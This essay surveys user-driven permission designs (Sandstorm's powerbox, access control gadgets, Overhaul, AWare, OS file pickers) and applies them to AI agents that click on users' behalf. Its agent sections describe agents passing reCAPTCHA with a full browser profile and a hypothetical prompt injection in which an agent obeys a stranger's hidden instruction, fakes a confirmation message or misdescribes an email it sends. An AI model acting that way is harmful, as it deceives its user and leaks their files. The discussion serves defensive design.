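Email works the same way. A conventional forum needs a mail server and its password to send notifications, and an attacker who takes over the forum can use the server to send spam. On Sandstorm, the forum would request an email recipient when a member sets up a profile. The member would pick one of their own addresses, and the forum could then send mail only to that address, much as with Yee's mail handle. The member could instead pick a grain that posts incoming messages in a chat room, and the forum wouldn't need to handle that case differently.

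The user can choose how much access to grant as well as which resource to share. A calendar application can offer read-only access and full access as separate options in the picker. An application can also display its own picker inside Sandstorm's window so that the user can specify exactly what to share. Sandstorm doesn't control that part of the screen, but the risk seems modest because the user has just chosen to share from the application that draws it, and the application requesting access still can't control what appears.

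### Grants that outlast the pick

When a user picks a calendar in Sandstorm, the requesting application can gain standing permission to use that one calendar. The application first receives a token that works only during the user's current session, but its server can exchange this for an access token that never expires and that the application can use at any time.

Sandstorm has two safeguards against forgotten grants. Each connection appears with a label, such as "your calendar, for adding events", in a list where the user can review and revoke connections. The application can also make a connection depend on permissions held by the person who created it. If that person loses one of them, or loses access to the requesting grain, Sandstorm cuts the connection. This stops former project members from using connections they set up while they were members. CapDesk had no good way to review or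 revoke grants, so this was an improvement, though the user still has to remember to check the list.

A single pick can also give access to people other than the one who made it. Renshaw (2016), in *Share many as one, with the Collections app*, describes an application for sharing a whole project at once. A user clicks "Add grain" in a collection, and the powerbox displays the available grains. If the user picks a spreadsheet, everyone who shares the collection can open it. Removing the spreadsheet from the collection ends their access to it, and removing a collaborator ends that person's access to everything in the collection.

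This is convenient for a team, and it matches what the user did, since adding something to a shared collection is a way of sharing it. But in the picker, the user chooses only which grain to add. The collection's own list determines who receives it, and that list can grow later. Someone who adds the salary spreadsheet when only two managers have access to the collection also shares it with anyone who joins later, and may not have thought of that when adding it.

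### How little use Sandstorm's powerbox got

In August 2016 Renshaw wrote that the powerbox was still in its early stages, and that the Collections app gave some idea of what it could do. The company behind Sandstorm later stopped operating as a startup, and the software continued as a community project.

Few applications ever used the mechanism. In January 2025, Pecaoco asked Sandstorm's mailing list for help with a small test in which one grain connected to another (*Access or session persistence*, 2025). Each time Pecaoco clicked a button in the first grain, the powerbox opened and showed the same choice again. Jake W, replying for the project, said the application should save the capability after the first pick and reuse it. He added that the powerbox had arrived late in Sandstorm's active development, so there were few examples of its effective use in production, especially between grains.

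His production example was a proxy for outgoing web requests, used most heavily by a news-feed reader. When an application first tries to contact an outside domain, the proxy requests access through the powerbox. It then saves the capability and uses it for all later requests to that domain. A feed reader has to fetch the same sites repeatedly, often unattended, and a user who had to pick each site every time would soon stop using the reader.

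Sandstorm's history shows that a platform can have a working powerbox and still see little benefit from it until application developers write software that makes requests and offers something to pick. Polaris avoided that problem by intercepting a dialog that Windows programs already used. Sandstorm could not do the same because web applications had no standard dialog for choosing a calendar or an email recipient. Most Sandstorm users had few chances to use a powerbox, so its history provides little evidence about whether users like them.

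## Access control gadgets: buttons that grant permission when pressed

A powerbox needs a list for the user to choose from, but taking a photograph involves no list. The user points the phone at something and presses a shutter button, and that press is the only designation. On phones in 2012, the button belonged to the app, so the operating system couldn't distinguish a photo the user wanted from one the app took by itself. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the system should own the button, which it called an access control gadget. An app would place the gadget in its own window, and the user would grant the app a permission by pressing it.

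The team, from the University of Washington and Microsoft, regarded CapDesk and Polaris as closely related systems that covered only files. They extended the idea to everything they considered the user's own: cameras, microphones, location, text messaging, the clipboard, the contact list, settings such as wiping the phone, and content held in other programs, such as a list of Facebook friends. An app starts with access to none of these. It does get processor time, some disk space and network access, the last because the team thought judging it was too much to ask of most users. As in Polaris, an app can therefore send anything it has received to anyone.

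### Who draws the button

Each kind of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program that controls all access to it. The camera monitor, for example, operates every camera on the device and supplies the camera gadgets. The operating system vendor must approve and sign each monitor, and users install new ones much as they install device drivers.

An app adds a gadget with a system call that specifies a position in the app's window, a resource such as "camera", and a gadget type such as "take-picture". The kernel, the core of the operating system, assigns that patch of the screen to the camera monitor, which draws the button. The app can move or resize the patch but can't read or change the pixels inside.

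A malicious app can still draw its own picture of a shutter button, but pressing it grants no permission because the picture isn't connected to the monitor. A real gadget that the user fails to see or misunderstands is more dangerous, and most of the display rules address that risk.

Gadgets must be opaque and completely visible. If anything covers part of one, the kernel greys it out and ignores presses on it. Without this rule, an app could lay the word "Copy" over a paste button. A gadget also works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and moving it disables it again. This stops a game from putting a camera button where the player is about to tap. The team assumed the wait wouldn't normally bother people, as the developers of Chrome and Firefox had assumed about similar delays.

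The press must also come from the user. The kernel sends input from the touchscreen, mouse or keyboard only to the program the user is working with, and no program can generate input for another. The kernel also draws the cursor over a gadget, so an app can't mislead the user about where a click will land.

These rules leave app designers little freedom, and a designer who dislikes the standard button may ask for permanent access to avoid it. Roesner and colleagues considered allowing a fixed choice of colours and sizes, with a review process for more unusual designs. They rejected unreviewed designs because people follow misleading labels, which their own experiment confirmed. The fixed choice would have suited most existing apps, since 40 of the 55 controls they examined in popular Android apps differed from a common form only in colour or size.

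### Programs inside programs

Web pages often contain material from other companies. Suppose a news site displays an advertisement that contains a location gadget. A reader who presses the gadget may think they are giving the news site access to their location, when they are giving it to the advertiser.

By default, only the outermost program can embed a working gadget. The news site can allow the advertisement to embed one for a particular resource. If the advertisement contains another program, that program needs permission from the advertisement, which must itself have permission from the news site. The kernel checks every level up to the top and displays a disabled gadget if permission is missing at any of them. Permission doesn't spread between levels, so pressing the advertisement's gadget doesn't give the news site access to the resource.

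Some tasks need two resources at once, such as a video call, which uses the camera and the microphone. A composition gadget grants both with one press, so the user doesn't have to press a separate button for each. Apps have to choose from a fixed set of combinations, which only a system update can extend. If apps could define their own, an app that needed only the camera could request everything behind a single button. The program that runs these combined buttons passes the press on to the camera and microphone monitors and has no access to either device.

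A fixed set of combinations seems workable. In 100 popular Android apps, the team found only three, used by five apps: camera with microphone, microphone with location, and camera with location.

### Keystrokes, forms and other programs' data

Many people copy text with Ctrl-C instead of pressing a copy button. The kernel can recognize such a keystroke, a drag of the mouse or a spoken "Take a picture" and report it to the right monitor, which treats it like a button press. A program then receives copied text only when the user pastes into it, instead of being able to read the clipboard at any time.

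Form filling works through text boxes. A browser may store a person's name, address and card number, and a shopping site may need some of them. The site embeds a card-number box that belongs to the monitor for stored form entries. The user types a number, picks a stored one or leaves the box blank, and the site receives the result when the user moves on. It doesn't receive the other stored entries.

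Ordinary programs can also offer gadgets for the data they hold. The team used such gadgets to build a more general powerbox, in which an app embeds a "Choose content" button. When the user presses it, a window opens where each program that stores the user's content displays its items. The team built such a display for Dropbox, the file storage service. When the user picks a file, Dropbox's gadget sends it to the requesting app.

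Unlike CapDesk's picker, this one never gains access to the file, so a flaw in it would expose less. Every monitor still depends on the kernel, however.

The user can also search in the picker by typing a query in the system's window. Each content program returns matching items, and the user picks one. For a request such as "the report from last week's thread", software could do the search without showing the requesting app all the results. The user would still have to recognize the right report and select it.

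### From the press to the photo

Take an expenses app that needs a picture of a receipt:

1. The app asks the kernel to put a camera gadget in its window. The kernel starts the camera monitor if necessary and tells it about the new gadget.
2. The monitor draws the button, which fades in and becomes active after 200 milliseconds in full view.
3. The user points the phone at the receipt and presses the button. The kernel sends the press to the camera monitor, with an anonymous identifier for the app.
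4. The monitor has the camera take one picture.
5. The monitor asks the kernel to transfer the picture, and the kernel delivers it to the app.

When the user presses the shutter button, the monitor takes the picture immediately and gives the app only the image. The user has chosen a moment and a view as well as a device. If the app instead received permission to use the camera once, it could save that permission and take the picture later, with the phone lying on a bedside table. Microsoft's patent on the design, *User-driven access control*, also describes giving the app the image and no other rights to the user's resources.

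Printing works in the opposite direction. When the user presses a print gadget, the kernel requests one document from the app and passes it to the printer.

Once the app has the picture, it can keep, copy or upload it. Roesner and colleagues' design controls which app gets something and when, but not what the app then does with it. They left that problem to techniques that track where data goes.

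### Four durations

An app that records video or gives directions needs access for longer than it takes to capture a single photo, so the team distinguished four durations of access. They called access UI-coupled if it happens in direct response to a user's action and lasts only as long as that action implies.

| Duration | Example | When the app has access | UI-coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | Taking a photo | At the press, for one item | Yes |
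| Session | Recording a video | From the press until the user stops it or the app closes | Yes |
| Scheduled | Backing up files every 12 hours | At times or places the user has set | No |
| Permanent | Reading every incoming text message | At any time until the user withdraws it | No |

For session and permanent access, the monitor lets the app use the resource directly. It records the permission in an access control list and checks that list whenever the app makes a request. A map app with a location session can check the phone's position at any time until the user ends the session. The team suggested that the system remind people when a session is still running in an app they haven't used for a while.

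Scheduled access is a standing permission limited to set times. Someone who wants a text message sent every month as a reminder to pay the rent already has to enter the date somewhere. If they enter it in a gadget, the system can limit the app to that date. The team proposed scheduled gadgets but doesn't describe building one. The proposal was meant for common triggers such as a time or a location, so an app that needs to act when someone beats the high score in a game would have to request permanent access.

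The user also grants permanent access through a gadget, but the team wanted to make this inconvenient. A monitor could require extra confirmation, and app stores could take longer to review apps that ask for permanent access. The design thus returns to what Yee calls admonition when no single user action specifies what the app will do. To withdraw a permission, the user would open a system control panel, perhaps with a reserved key combination such as Ctrl-Alt-Del.

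### Browser flaws the design would remove

The team used about 2,500 lines of code to build the gadgets into ServiceOS, a research operating system that already isolated programs and their parts of the screen. Adapting Microsoft Word took about 145 more lines, which suggests that developers could have adopted gadgets with little work once a system supplied them.

To estimate the security benefit, Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Most were memory errors, failures to isolate websites and similar faults that gadgets don't address. Of the vulnerabilities that involved access to the user's own resources, they judged that the design would rule out 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. Among these were vulnerabilities that let a site read private files or stored form entries, fake a mouse drag, or trick the user into clicking a security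 prompt.

These counts amount to 82% and 96%, but only within that category, which contained about one in nine of the vulnerabilities collected. The team analysed descriptions of the flaws rather than attacking a finished product, and new monitors would introduce their own bugs. Two of the eight remaining Chrome flaws were mistakes in handling stored form entries, which a poorly written monitor could repeat. The other six let an attacker exploit a program through content the user had moved into it, such as pasted text with a hidden script. The user did choose to paste that text, so the gadget would deliver it.

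### What people already expected

In an online survey of 139 people, the largest group, just over 40%, wrongly believed that a program could read text copied to the clipboard only when the user pasted it. Access control gadgets would enforce that restriction.

Another 186 people looked at screenshots of real Android apps that used location, the camera or text messages. For each one, they said when the app could use the resource and when it should be able to. On average across the three resources, most thought an app couldn't use the resource before they pressed the related button, and even more thought it shouldn't be able to. Most people knew that apps could check location without a press, though, and they minded this less than access to the camera or text messages.

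People were less accurate about standing permission. In one scenario, an app sent a text message after a missed call. Android let such an app send messages at any time, but 62% believed it could do so only after a missed call, and 74% thought it should be limited in that way. The team took this as support for scheduled gadgets, although the trigger in this scenario was a missed call rather than a time or place.

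Both samples were about four-fifths male, and the questions were about existing apps. The surveys show that the proposed rules match what many people assume, but not how people would behave with gadgets on their own phones, or whether they would notice that some buttons grant permissions and others don't.

### From nine apps to five

Gadgets are of little use if most apps need to act without a button press. The team tested this with the 50 most popular paid and 50 most popular free Android apps on 3 November 2011. They searched each app's menus for the feature behind each permission it requested, and recorded 143 accesses to the camera, microphone, location, calls, text messages, contacts and calendar.

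Of these, 89 (62%) were UI-coupled. Another 11 could run on a schedule, and 12 needed permanent access. A further 11 served purposes unrelated to the app's main one, such as advertising. The team couldn't determine the reason for the remaining 20.

The result is more favourable when counted by app, because the awkward accesses were concentrated in a few apps. The team judged that 91 of the 100 apps needed only UI-coupled access to do their job. Three of the other nine needed access only at predictable times, such as a weather app that checks the location regularly, and scheduled gadgets covered these. A fourth only displayed private information on the phone's home screen, and could embed the calendar program's own display instead of reading the calendar. The remaining five had to respond to events that no user action starts. For example, antivirus apps check text messages as they arrive,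 and some calling apps intercept outgoing calls to send them over the internet.

So 95 of the 100 apps could manage without permanent access. This figure is easy to confuse with the share of accesses that follow a press. Roesner's (2014) dissertation, *Security and Privacy from Untrusted Applications in Modern and Emerging Client Platforms*, at one point gives 95% as the share of accesses coupled to a user's actions, but the original count was 62%. The figure of 95 apps depends on two decisions by the team. They didn't count advertising as a need for access, which is reasonable for users but not for a developer who relies on advertising income. They also assumed that none of the 20 unexplained accesses met a background need. If some of those were legitimate, more than five apps would need permanent access.

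### The kernel and the name on the app

The design assumes that nobody has tampered with the kernel. Every guarantee about pixels, presses and delivery depends on the kernel, and an attacker who controls it can fake a press. The team treated protecting the kernel as separate work. All permission systems share this weakness, but gadgets also required features that ordinary phones of the time lacked, including a safe way for one app to display another's controls. Roesner later built that display feature into a modified version of Android.

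The design also assumes that users know which app they are dealing with. If someone installs a fake Facebook app and presses its camera button, the system works as designed and gives the photo to the fake app. The rule for nested programs assumes that people are more aware of the outermost program than of those inside it, but the team didn't test this. Roesner acknowledges that a user can't easily tell where an embedded part of a window comes from, or even that it is embedded.

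An app can also place a real gadget in a misleading context. The team gives the example of a tic-tac-toe game in which the circles are location buttons. The player presses a genuine, fully visible button, which satisfies every display rule, but doesn't intend to share a location. The team concedes that gadgets may make such tricks easier than intrusive prompts do. But they argue that people click through prompts anyway, and that a developer who builds such a game has shown clear malice and can be prosecuted. The threat of prosecution might deter an established company, but probably not an anonymous developer.

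### Apps that act when nobody touches them

The 2011 apps mostly acted in response to touch. Micinski, Votipka and colleagues (2017), in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, rechecked this with 150 popular free apps from 2016. They modified each app to log every screen event and every use of a protected resource. Two people then separately judged whether each use followed from something the user was doing.

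Apps used the camera, microphone, calendar and stored media almost entirely in response to the user. They used contacts, location and text messages both in response to the user and in the background, and mostly used Bluetooth and account details in the background. Many background location checks had no obvious reason, even in apps that used location sensibly elsewhere. The two studies don't measure a trend, because the 2012 team asked what an app's features required, while this study recorded what apps did. Together they suggest that gadgets suit cameras and microphones well but would cover only part of the use of location and contacts.

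Micinski and colleagues also showed 961 people short slideshows of an invented app. After a click on a related button, 90% expected the app to use the resource, compared with 25% when the app did nothing visible. Seeing the app use a resource after a click didn't make people more likely to expect background use later. This is a problem for phones that ask only at first use and then allow all later use, because the person who agreed had a particular click in mind. Micinski and colleagues recommend treating the click itself as permission and asking separately about background use.

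Roesner writes that the approach "does not translate well" to Microsoft's Kinect or Google Glass, which take in video and audio continuously and hardly involve clicks. An app that translates any sign its wearer looks at needs the camera all the time, and the wearer may also give commands through the camera. She proposed that devices take their rules from their surroundings instead, which moves the decision from the user to whoever controls the place. A locker room, for instance, could signal to the device that apps should receive no video there.

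When an AI agent works in the background, no user is there to press an access control gadget, and no developer knew in advance which gadgets to provide. A developer can put a camera gadget in an expenses app because its users will want to photograph receipts. But an agent asked to prepare for tomorrow's meeting might need a calendar entry, then an email thread mentioned in the entry, then a file mentioned in the thread. It finds out about each later item only by reading the one before.

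A scheduled gadget would help with the first difficulty. A user could choose the quarterly report, Jo's address and five o'clock every Friday, and the agent could then send the file while the user was away. Preparing for the meeting is different because the user can't yet choose the targets when handing over the job. The agent would need permanent access to the mailbox and files, which the 2012 design discouraged and treated as a rare exception.

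Roesner and Kohno, two of the gadget's designers, co-wrote *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that neither of the usual permission models fits AI agents. Asking for permission at installation assumes that people know what a program will need, but an agent's needs emerge as it works. Asking at the moment of use suits a phone app that requests a few things as the user moves through its screens, but an agent may need several pieces of personal data for one request, and frequent interruptions would defeat the purpose of handing over the work.

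One proposal is to predict the user's answers to permission requests. In a study of this approach, 205 people decided which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. A language model then predicted each person's further decisions from their earlier ones and from the choices of people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% when it had no history for the person. The study covered only data sharing, not other actions such as deleting files or making payments.

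At that accuracy, about one decision in seven differs from what the person would have chosen. Unlike a working gadget, the prediction may also grant access to something the user never selected, partly because other people would have allowed it. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues contrasted gadgets with an earlier system that guessed users' wishes from their past behaviour. They wrote that their technique "requires no such inference", which was true because the user granted access by pressing a button.

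## Tying a real human input to the right operation

A press on an access control gadget shows what the user wants only if a person made the press, could see what the button did, and wanted the operation that followed. Malware can generate a click without anyone touching the phone. A malicious app can cover a real button with a picture of something else, so the person pressing it doesn't know what it does. And someone can press a genuine, fully visible video button believing it takes still photos, and so give the app access to the microphone as well as the camera.

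Designers found fairly reliable ways to block artificial clicks on the computers and phones of the 2010s, but stopping people from pressing real buttons by mistake was much harder. AI agents that work a mouse and keyboard have made artificial clicks a problem again, because the agents' owners want them to click.

### Faked and misdirected clicks

Many platforms let programs generate input, partly so that developers can test their interfaces automatically, but malware can do the same. *AWare* (Petracca, Reineh and colleagues, 2017) cites reports of Android malware that generated its own clicks, in families that reached between 4.5 million and 18.5 million devices. For their work on gadgets, Roesner and colleagues collected browser flaws, including seven that let a website fake a user's action.

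The remedy is to track where input comes from. Touchscreens, mice and keyboards send their signals through device drivers, so the part of the system that receives those signals can distinguish them from events that a program generated. Android's security rules, for example, let only a trusted system service read the input devices directly. The X Window System, which displays the windows on many Linux computers, offered two ways for one program to send artificial input to another. Only one of them flagged the event, so researchers who wanted to exclude both had to change the system to label each event with its source.

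In clickjacking, an attacker tricks a person into making a real click by controlling what they see. A program may disguise a button, or make a permission prompt appear just where someone is about to click. Roesner and colleagues' collection of flaws included five of this kind in Chrome and Firefox. The usual defence, which gadgets also use, is to ignore a click unless the control has been fully visible for a moment.

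Adobe's Flash Player, a browser plug-in of the period, had a cruder rule. It allowed pasting only through Ctrl-V and required a click or keystroke before granting other permissions. Even a click on a pause button would satisfy the second requirement, although it shows only that someone was there, not that they meant to grant the permission.

### An accurate cursor over misleading buttons

The EROS Trusted Window System, a 2004 research design, let an application turn any part of its window into a copy or paste button. The application controlled the button's appearance, and the system drew only the cursor. When the cursor passed over a button, it displayed a short description of the button's real function.

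Roesner and colleagues tested this arrangement in their survey of 139 people. In the attack trials, the button's label contradicted the cursor text, which was always correct.

Most participants (61%) said they hadn't noticed the cursor text. Of those who had, 44% reported noticing a contradiction, or about one in six of all participants. People generally followed the button, and 87% of the attack trials succeeded. About half the participants had read about the cursor text in their instructions, but this made no significant difference to whether they noticed it or how often the attack worked.

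The design provided only part of a trusted path. The click came from a person and no application could forge the cursor text, but the attacker still controlled the part of the screen that people read. Roesner and colleagues concluded that the system has to determine everything the user sees on a control that grants access. The result is good evidence against putting a small trustworthy label next to a large untrustworthy one. It is weaker evidence for gadgets, because the team didn't repeat the task with buttons drawn by the system, and participants in an online survey had little to lose by choosing wrongly.

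### Overhaul's two-second rule

Gadgets require developers to change their apps, and the 2012 version also needed an operating system that hardly anyone had. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) aims to provide some of the same protection on Linux without changing any applications. A legitimate program usually turns on the camera or microphone right after the user does something in it, so Overhaul lets a program use the camera, microphone, clipboard or screen contents only if it has received real input in the last two seconds. A limit of less than one second could block legitimate programs.

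Suppose the user clicks the call button in Skype. The display server, which receives all input, checks that the click came from hardware and that Skype's window has been visible long enough. It then sends the kernel a record of which program was clicked and when. When Skype requests the microphone, the kernel grants the request if it came soon enough after the click. An alert appears on top of everything else on the screen, with a picture the user chose in advance so that other programs can't imitate the alert.

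Many programs consist of several processes, and the one that receives the click may not be the one that needs the camera. A browser, for example, may run a video call in a separate process from its main window. Overhaul therefore copies the record of the click whenever one process starts another or sends it a message. This allows ordinary software to work, but a click in one program can also let an unrelated program use the camera if the two communicate.

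Petracca and colleagues describe a broader weakness, in which a malicious program exploits a click in another program by making its own request first. Overhaul's design seems to prevent the simple version of this attack, because the kernel records which process received the click. The malicious program would need a message from that process or a click of its own.

Onarlioglu and colleagues had 46 computer science students make a Skype call with Overhaul running, and all of them found it identical to using Skype normally. The students then searched the web while a hidden program tried to use the camera. Overhaul blocked the attempt and showed an alert. Of the 46 students, 24 stopped to report it, 16 mentioned it when the experimenter asked, and 6 had noticed nothing unusual. This is a good result for an alert, but the students were doing nothing that would explain camera use. Overhaul also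 shows an alert when a program legitimately uses the camera, the microphone or the screen contents, though not the clipboard, and people might pay less attention to the alerts after seeing them for a few weeks.

One of the researchers also ran spying software on two of their own computers for 21 days. It collected passwords, emails, voice recordings and pictures of a bank account on the unprotected computer, but nothing on the one with Overhaul. The spyware stayed in the background and didn't try to attract a click, which is the case Overhaul handles best.

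Overhaul can't determine what a click was for. A program that receives a click on its Help menu may turn on the microphone within the next two seconds. Onarlioglu and colleagues accept that their guarantees are strictly weaker than those of gadgets, and rely on the alert to expose programs that misuse a click. The time limit also broke the delayed capture feature in several screenshot tools, because the click expired before the capture.

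In their Android study, Micinski and colleagues classed an app's use of a resource as interactive if a related event came immediately before it, such as a click on a button marked "contacts", or if the resource was the main focus of the screen, such as location on a map. A timer doesn't check whether the event was related, and it would cut off a map that the user was watching without touching. Apps use cameras and microphones almost entirely interactively, so these were suitable devices for Overhaul to protect. For background use, Micinski and colleagues suggest asking when the app starts, because people in their survey were more likely to expect background use after a request at that point.

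### AUDACIOUS and AWare

*AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) brought gadgets to Android without modifying the operating system. It has no special kernel to guard the button, so it combines analysis of the app's code with checks while the app is running. According to Petracca and colleagues, those checks cover misleading text, the contrast between text and background, anything obscuring the gadget, and where and when the user presses it. Developers still have to build the gadgets into their apps, but nobody has to wait for phone makers to change Android. The app's designer still controls most of what surrounds the gadget, which an attacker can exploit.

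AWare, a system that Petracca and colleagues built into a modified Android, requires no changes to apps and lets them draw their own buttons. The first time a button leads to a sensitive operation, AWare shows the user a request that names the app, the sensors, the operation and the button. For example, the request might be for a photo app to use the front camera and microphone to record video when the user presses a certain icon.

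If the user agrees, AWare stores an operation binding, which consists of the app, the sensors, the operation, the type of input, the button, and the layout of the screen around the button. Later presses work without another prompt as long as all of these stay the same. If the app starts recording sound from its photo button, or moves its video button to the photo screen, the binding no longer matches and AWare prompts the user again.

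The layout includes the window's position, background, borders and title, and where its controls are. It leaves out the text and pictures inside the window, because those change in normal use. AWare also records which of an app's windows lead to which others. If a malicious app displays a copy of another app's recording screen, it has reached that screen by a route the user never approved, so AWare displays a request with the malicious app's real name.

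Petracca and colleagues compared AWare with other systems by testing 90 people in six groups of 15. They told everyone beforehand that attacks on audio and video data were possible. The participants used SimpleFilters, a photo app the researchers wrote to try four tricks. The table shows how often each trick worked in four of the groups. The gadget group's phones also ran the kind of checks used in AUDACIOUS.

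| Trick | Permission at first use | Input timing, as in Overhaul | Gadgets with checks | AWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo button also starts recording sound | 93% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A video button appears on the photo screen | 87% | 93% | 87% | 7% |
| A video button replaces the photo button for the fifth of six pictures | 87% | 93% | 87% | 7% |
| SimpleFilters imitates the note-taking app Google Keep | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0% |

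Gadgets completely stopped the photo-button trick, because the system determines what a gadget does and the app can't change it. They failed when the gadget was genuine but the person expected a different one. People taking pictures looked at the scene and pressed where they expected the photo button to be. Gadgets also didn't help against the imitation of Google Keep, a problem the 2012 team had deliberately set aside. Displaying the name of the app's developer on another group's phones reduced the imitation's success rate to 47%.

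AWare did much better, though the experiment favoured it in one respect. Its users received an extra request at the moment of each attack, but the session was short and such requests were rare, so they had little time to get used to clicking them away. Even so, one person, or 7% of a group of 15, read a request that correctly described the operation and approved it by mistake.

In a separate test, 24 people used AWare on a phone for a week with 21 popular apps. They made an average of 2.28 more decisions per app than they would have with permission at first use. Instagram, for example, needed about six decisions, after which AWare allowed more than 3,400 operations without further prompts. This suggests that the extra work is bearable. But the field test didn't include the attacks, so it can't show whether people still read AWare's requests carefully after a week of using it.

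AWare also initially blocked some apps that act without a button press, including one that takes a picture when the user smiles and anti-theft apps that photograph anyone who enters the wrong passcode. The researchers later added a way to grant apps like the smile-triggered camera lasting access, with a warning. AWare doesn't cover location or motion sensors, which the researchers thought needed a different approach.

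In Yee's terms, AWare adds an admonition to a designation. After the user presses a video button, AWare prompts them to confirm that they meant to record video. Yee's objection to needless prompts applies whenever the app is legitimate. The table suggests that the prompt is still worthwhile, because a press alone doesn't show which button the user thought they were pressing.

### Agents that do their own clicking

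All these systems treat input from software as suspect, but an AI agent that operates a browser or a desktop produces such input because its user asked it to. If the user tells an agent to send Jo the quarterly report, the agent may open the mail program, fill in the address and click Send, and the mail program may be unable to distinguish these actions from the user's own.

Browsers flag each click as either real input or generated by the web page's own code. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026), which describes a browsing agent, shows that an agent's clicks can also be flagged as real input. The flag is therefore still evidence that the page's code didn't generate the click, but it is no longer evidence that a person clicked.

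Websites can often recognize an agent by watching it for longer. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), 12 people and several AI agents and scripted bots carried out three web tasks. The study trained four classifiers on measurements of the browser, its activity and the timing of its input. All four correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test set, and their only mistakes were confusing agents and bots with each other. Agents were easy to tell from people partly because they pause to reason between requests. The median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 seconds for people.

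*FP-Agent* (2026) found that agents' typing differs substantially from human typing, and that some agents paste text into forms instead of pressing keys. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested agents at five levels of disguise, up to replaying real people's recorded mouse movements, and its detector caught every agent session. But the paper didn't test agents that simulate input through the operating system, as an agent that controls the whole desktop might.

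These detectors would be hard to use for authorization. They classify a whole visit from dozens of measurements, while a gadget has to accept or refuse a single press before the photo is taken or the message is sent. The evidence on false alarms is also thin. The detectors misclassified none of the 24 human visits, but the true false-alarm rate could still be around one in ten. If a Send button failed that often, people would soon turn the check off.

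*Broken Gates* (2026) tested commercial services that websites use to keep bots out. Google's reCAPTCHA rejected all four agents in the study until the browser had a full user profile, and then admitted all of them, however they typed or clicked. The study concludes that reCAPTCHA relies strongly on lasting account identity. An agent working in its owner's everyday browser already has that identity. Such a check therefore repeats the mistake of ambient authority by treating any action in an account as the owner's.

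The browser or operating system delivers the agent's clicks, so unlike the website, it doesn't have to guess where they came from. It could label them by source, as the modified X server did in Overhaul. The agent's clicks would then work on ordinary buttons but not on gadgets, so the agent could write the message to Jo and fill in the address, and the user would press Send. This works only if the platform controls every route the agent has to the screen. If the agent operates a virtual computer from outside, its clicks may look like those of a physical mouse.

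A rule like Overhaul's would work badly for an agent even with perfect labels. When the user presses Enter to submit the request, the agent's program receives genuine human input, so the rule would let it do anything for two seconds. The rule would then refuse everything during the minutes or hours the agent spent doing the work.

AWare's bindings have a different gap, which is that they include the app, the operation and the button, but not a file or a recipient. That is enough for a camera, where the user chooses the target by pointing the phone at it. If a similar system covered email, a user who had once approved the agent's Send operation would have approved sending to the stranger as well as to Jo. To prevent this, the binding would have to include the address and the attachment, but then the user would get a new request for almost every errand.

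### Confirmations that only a person can give

One AWare feature, designed to protect users from malicious apps, would also restrict agents. On phones with a fingerprint reader, only the owner's fingerprint can approve a new binding. An agent can move a pointer and press on-screen keys, but it can't supply a fingerprint. A platform could require this kind of confirmation for a few operations, such as paying someone new or sending a file outside the company, and let the agent click freely everywhere else.

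A fingerprint proves that the owner was present, but the owner also has to see an accurate description of what they are approving. Overhaul and AWare both mark their messages with a picture that only the user is supposed to know, so that the user can recognize real ones. But some agents, including OpenAI's Codex when it operates a computer, work from screenshots. An agent that can see the whole screen can also see the secret picture, and a prompt injection might get it to display a convincing fake message. To prevent this, the platform would have to leave its own messages out of the screenshots it gives the agent.

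The experiment with the misleading buttons also suggests that it would be safer for the platform to write the entire request from the tool call, including the address and the name of the attached file, and to leave out the agent's explanation. An agent that has obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction may sincerely say that it is about to send the report to Jo. If that description appears in large type above the real address in small type, most people will probably read the description rather than the address.

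## What shipped systems kept of designation and where they went back to standing permission

Apple and Google have brought pickers and permission buttons to far more people than CapDesk or Sandstorm did. When someone chooses a profile photo in an Android app, or opens a document in an app from the Mac App Store, the operating system can draw the picker and give the app only what the person picked. Both companies also kept broader permissions for programs that need a whole photo library or disk.

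### Apple's Powerbox

Since June 2012, Apple has required new apps in the Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. A sandboxed app starts with its own private folder and no access to the user's documents. Its developer can add permissions, called entitlements, which Apple checks when it reviews the app. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) describes one called User Selected Files, which turns on a file picker still called Powerbox.

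According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the system shows the open and save panels in a separate process, then extends the app's sandbox to include whatever the user chose. Dragging a file to the app's icon in the Dock has the same effect. This is built into macOS, whereas Polaris had to copy files back and forth to do it on Windows.

If the user picks a folder, the app gets everything in it, including nested folders. A user who picks the Finance folder to share a report also gives the app any salary files stored there.

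AppCoda's *Deploying Mac Apps Outside App Store* explains that an app's access to a file the user picked normally ends when the app closes, and the user then has to pick the file again. An app can avoid this by saving a "security-scoped bookmark", which lets it reopen the file after a restart. The app can create the bookmark without further action from the user, so it can turn one pick into standing permission for that file.

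### What each platform grants

Most other platforms also pair a narrow grant with a broader one.

| System | What the user does | What the program gets | How long it lasts | Broader permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS App Sandbox | Picks a file or folder | That file, or the folder and its contents | Until the app closes, or longer with a bookmark | Standard folders such as Music; Full Disk Access |
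| Sandboxed Windows apps | Picks a file or folder | That item | While the app runs, or longer if the app saves the grant | All files the user can open |
| Flatpak (Linux) | Picks a file in a system dialog | That file | Can outlast the session | The home folder, or nearly all files |
| Android photo picker | Picks photos or videos | Those items | Until the app stops or the phone restarts, unless the app saves the grant | The whole photo and video library |
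| Android document picker | Picks a file or folder | That item | Until the phone restarts, unless the app saves the grant | All-files access |
| Chrome file picker | Picks a file or folder | That item | Until the site's tabs close, or on later visits if the user agrees | None for the whole disk |
| Google Drive per-file permission | Picks a file in Google's picker | That file, plus any the app created | Until the user withdraws it | The whole Drive |
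| iOS location button | Presses it | The phone's location | One session | Location while using the app, or always |
| Android 17 location button | Presses it | Precise location | One session | Continuing precise location |
| Chrome location button | Presses it and agrees in a dialog | Location | One visit or all visits | Automatic and continuous location |

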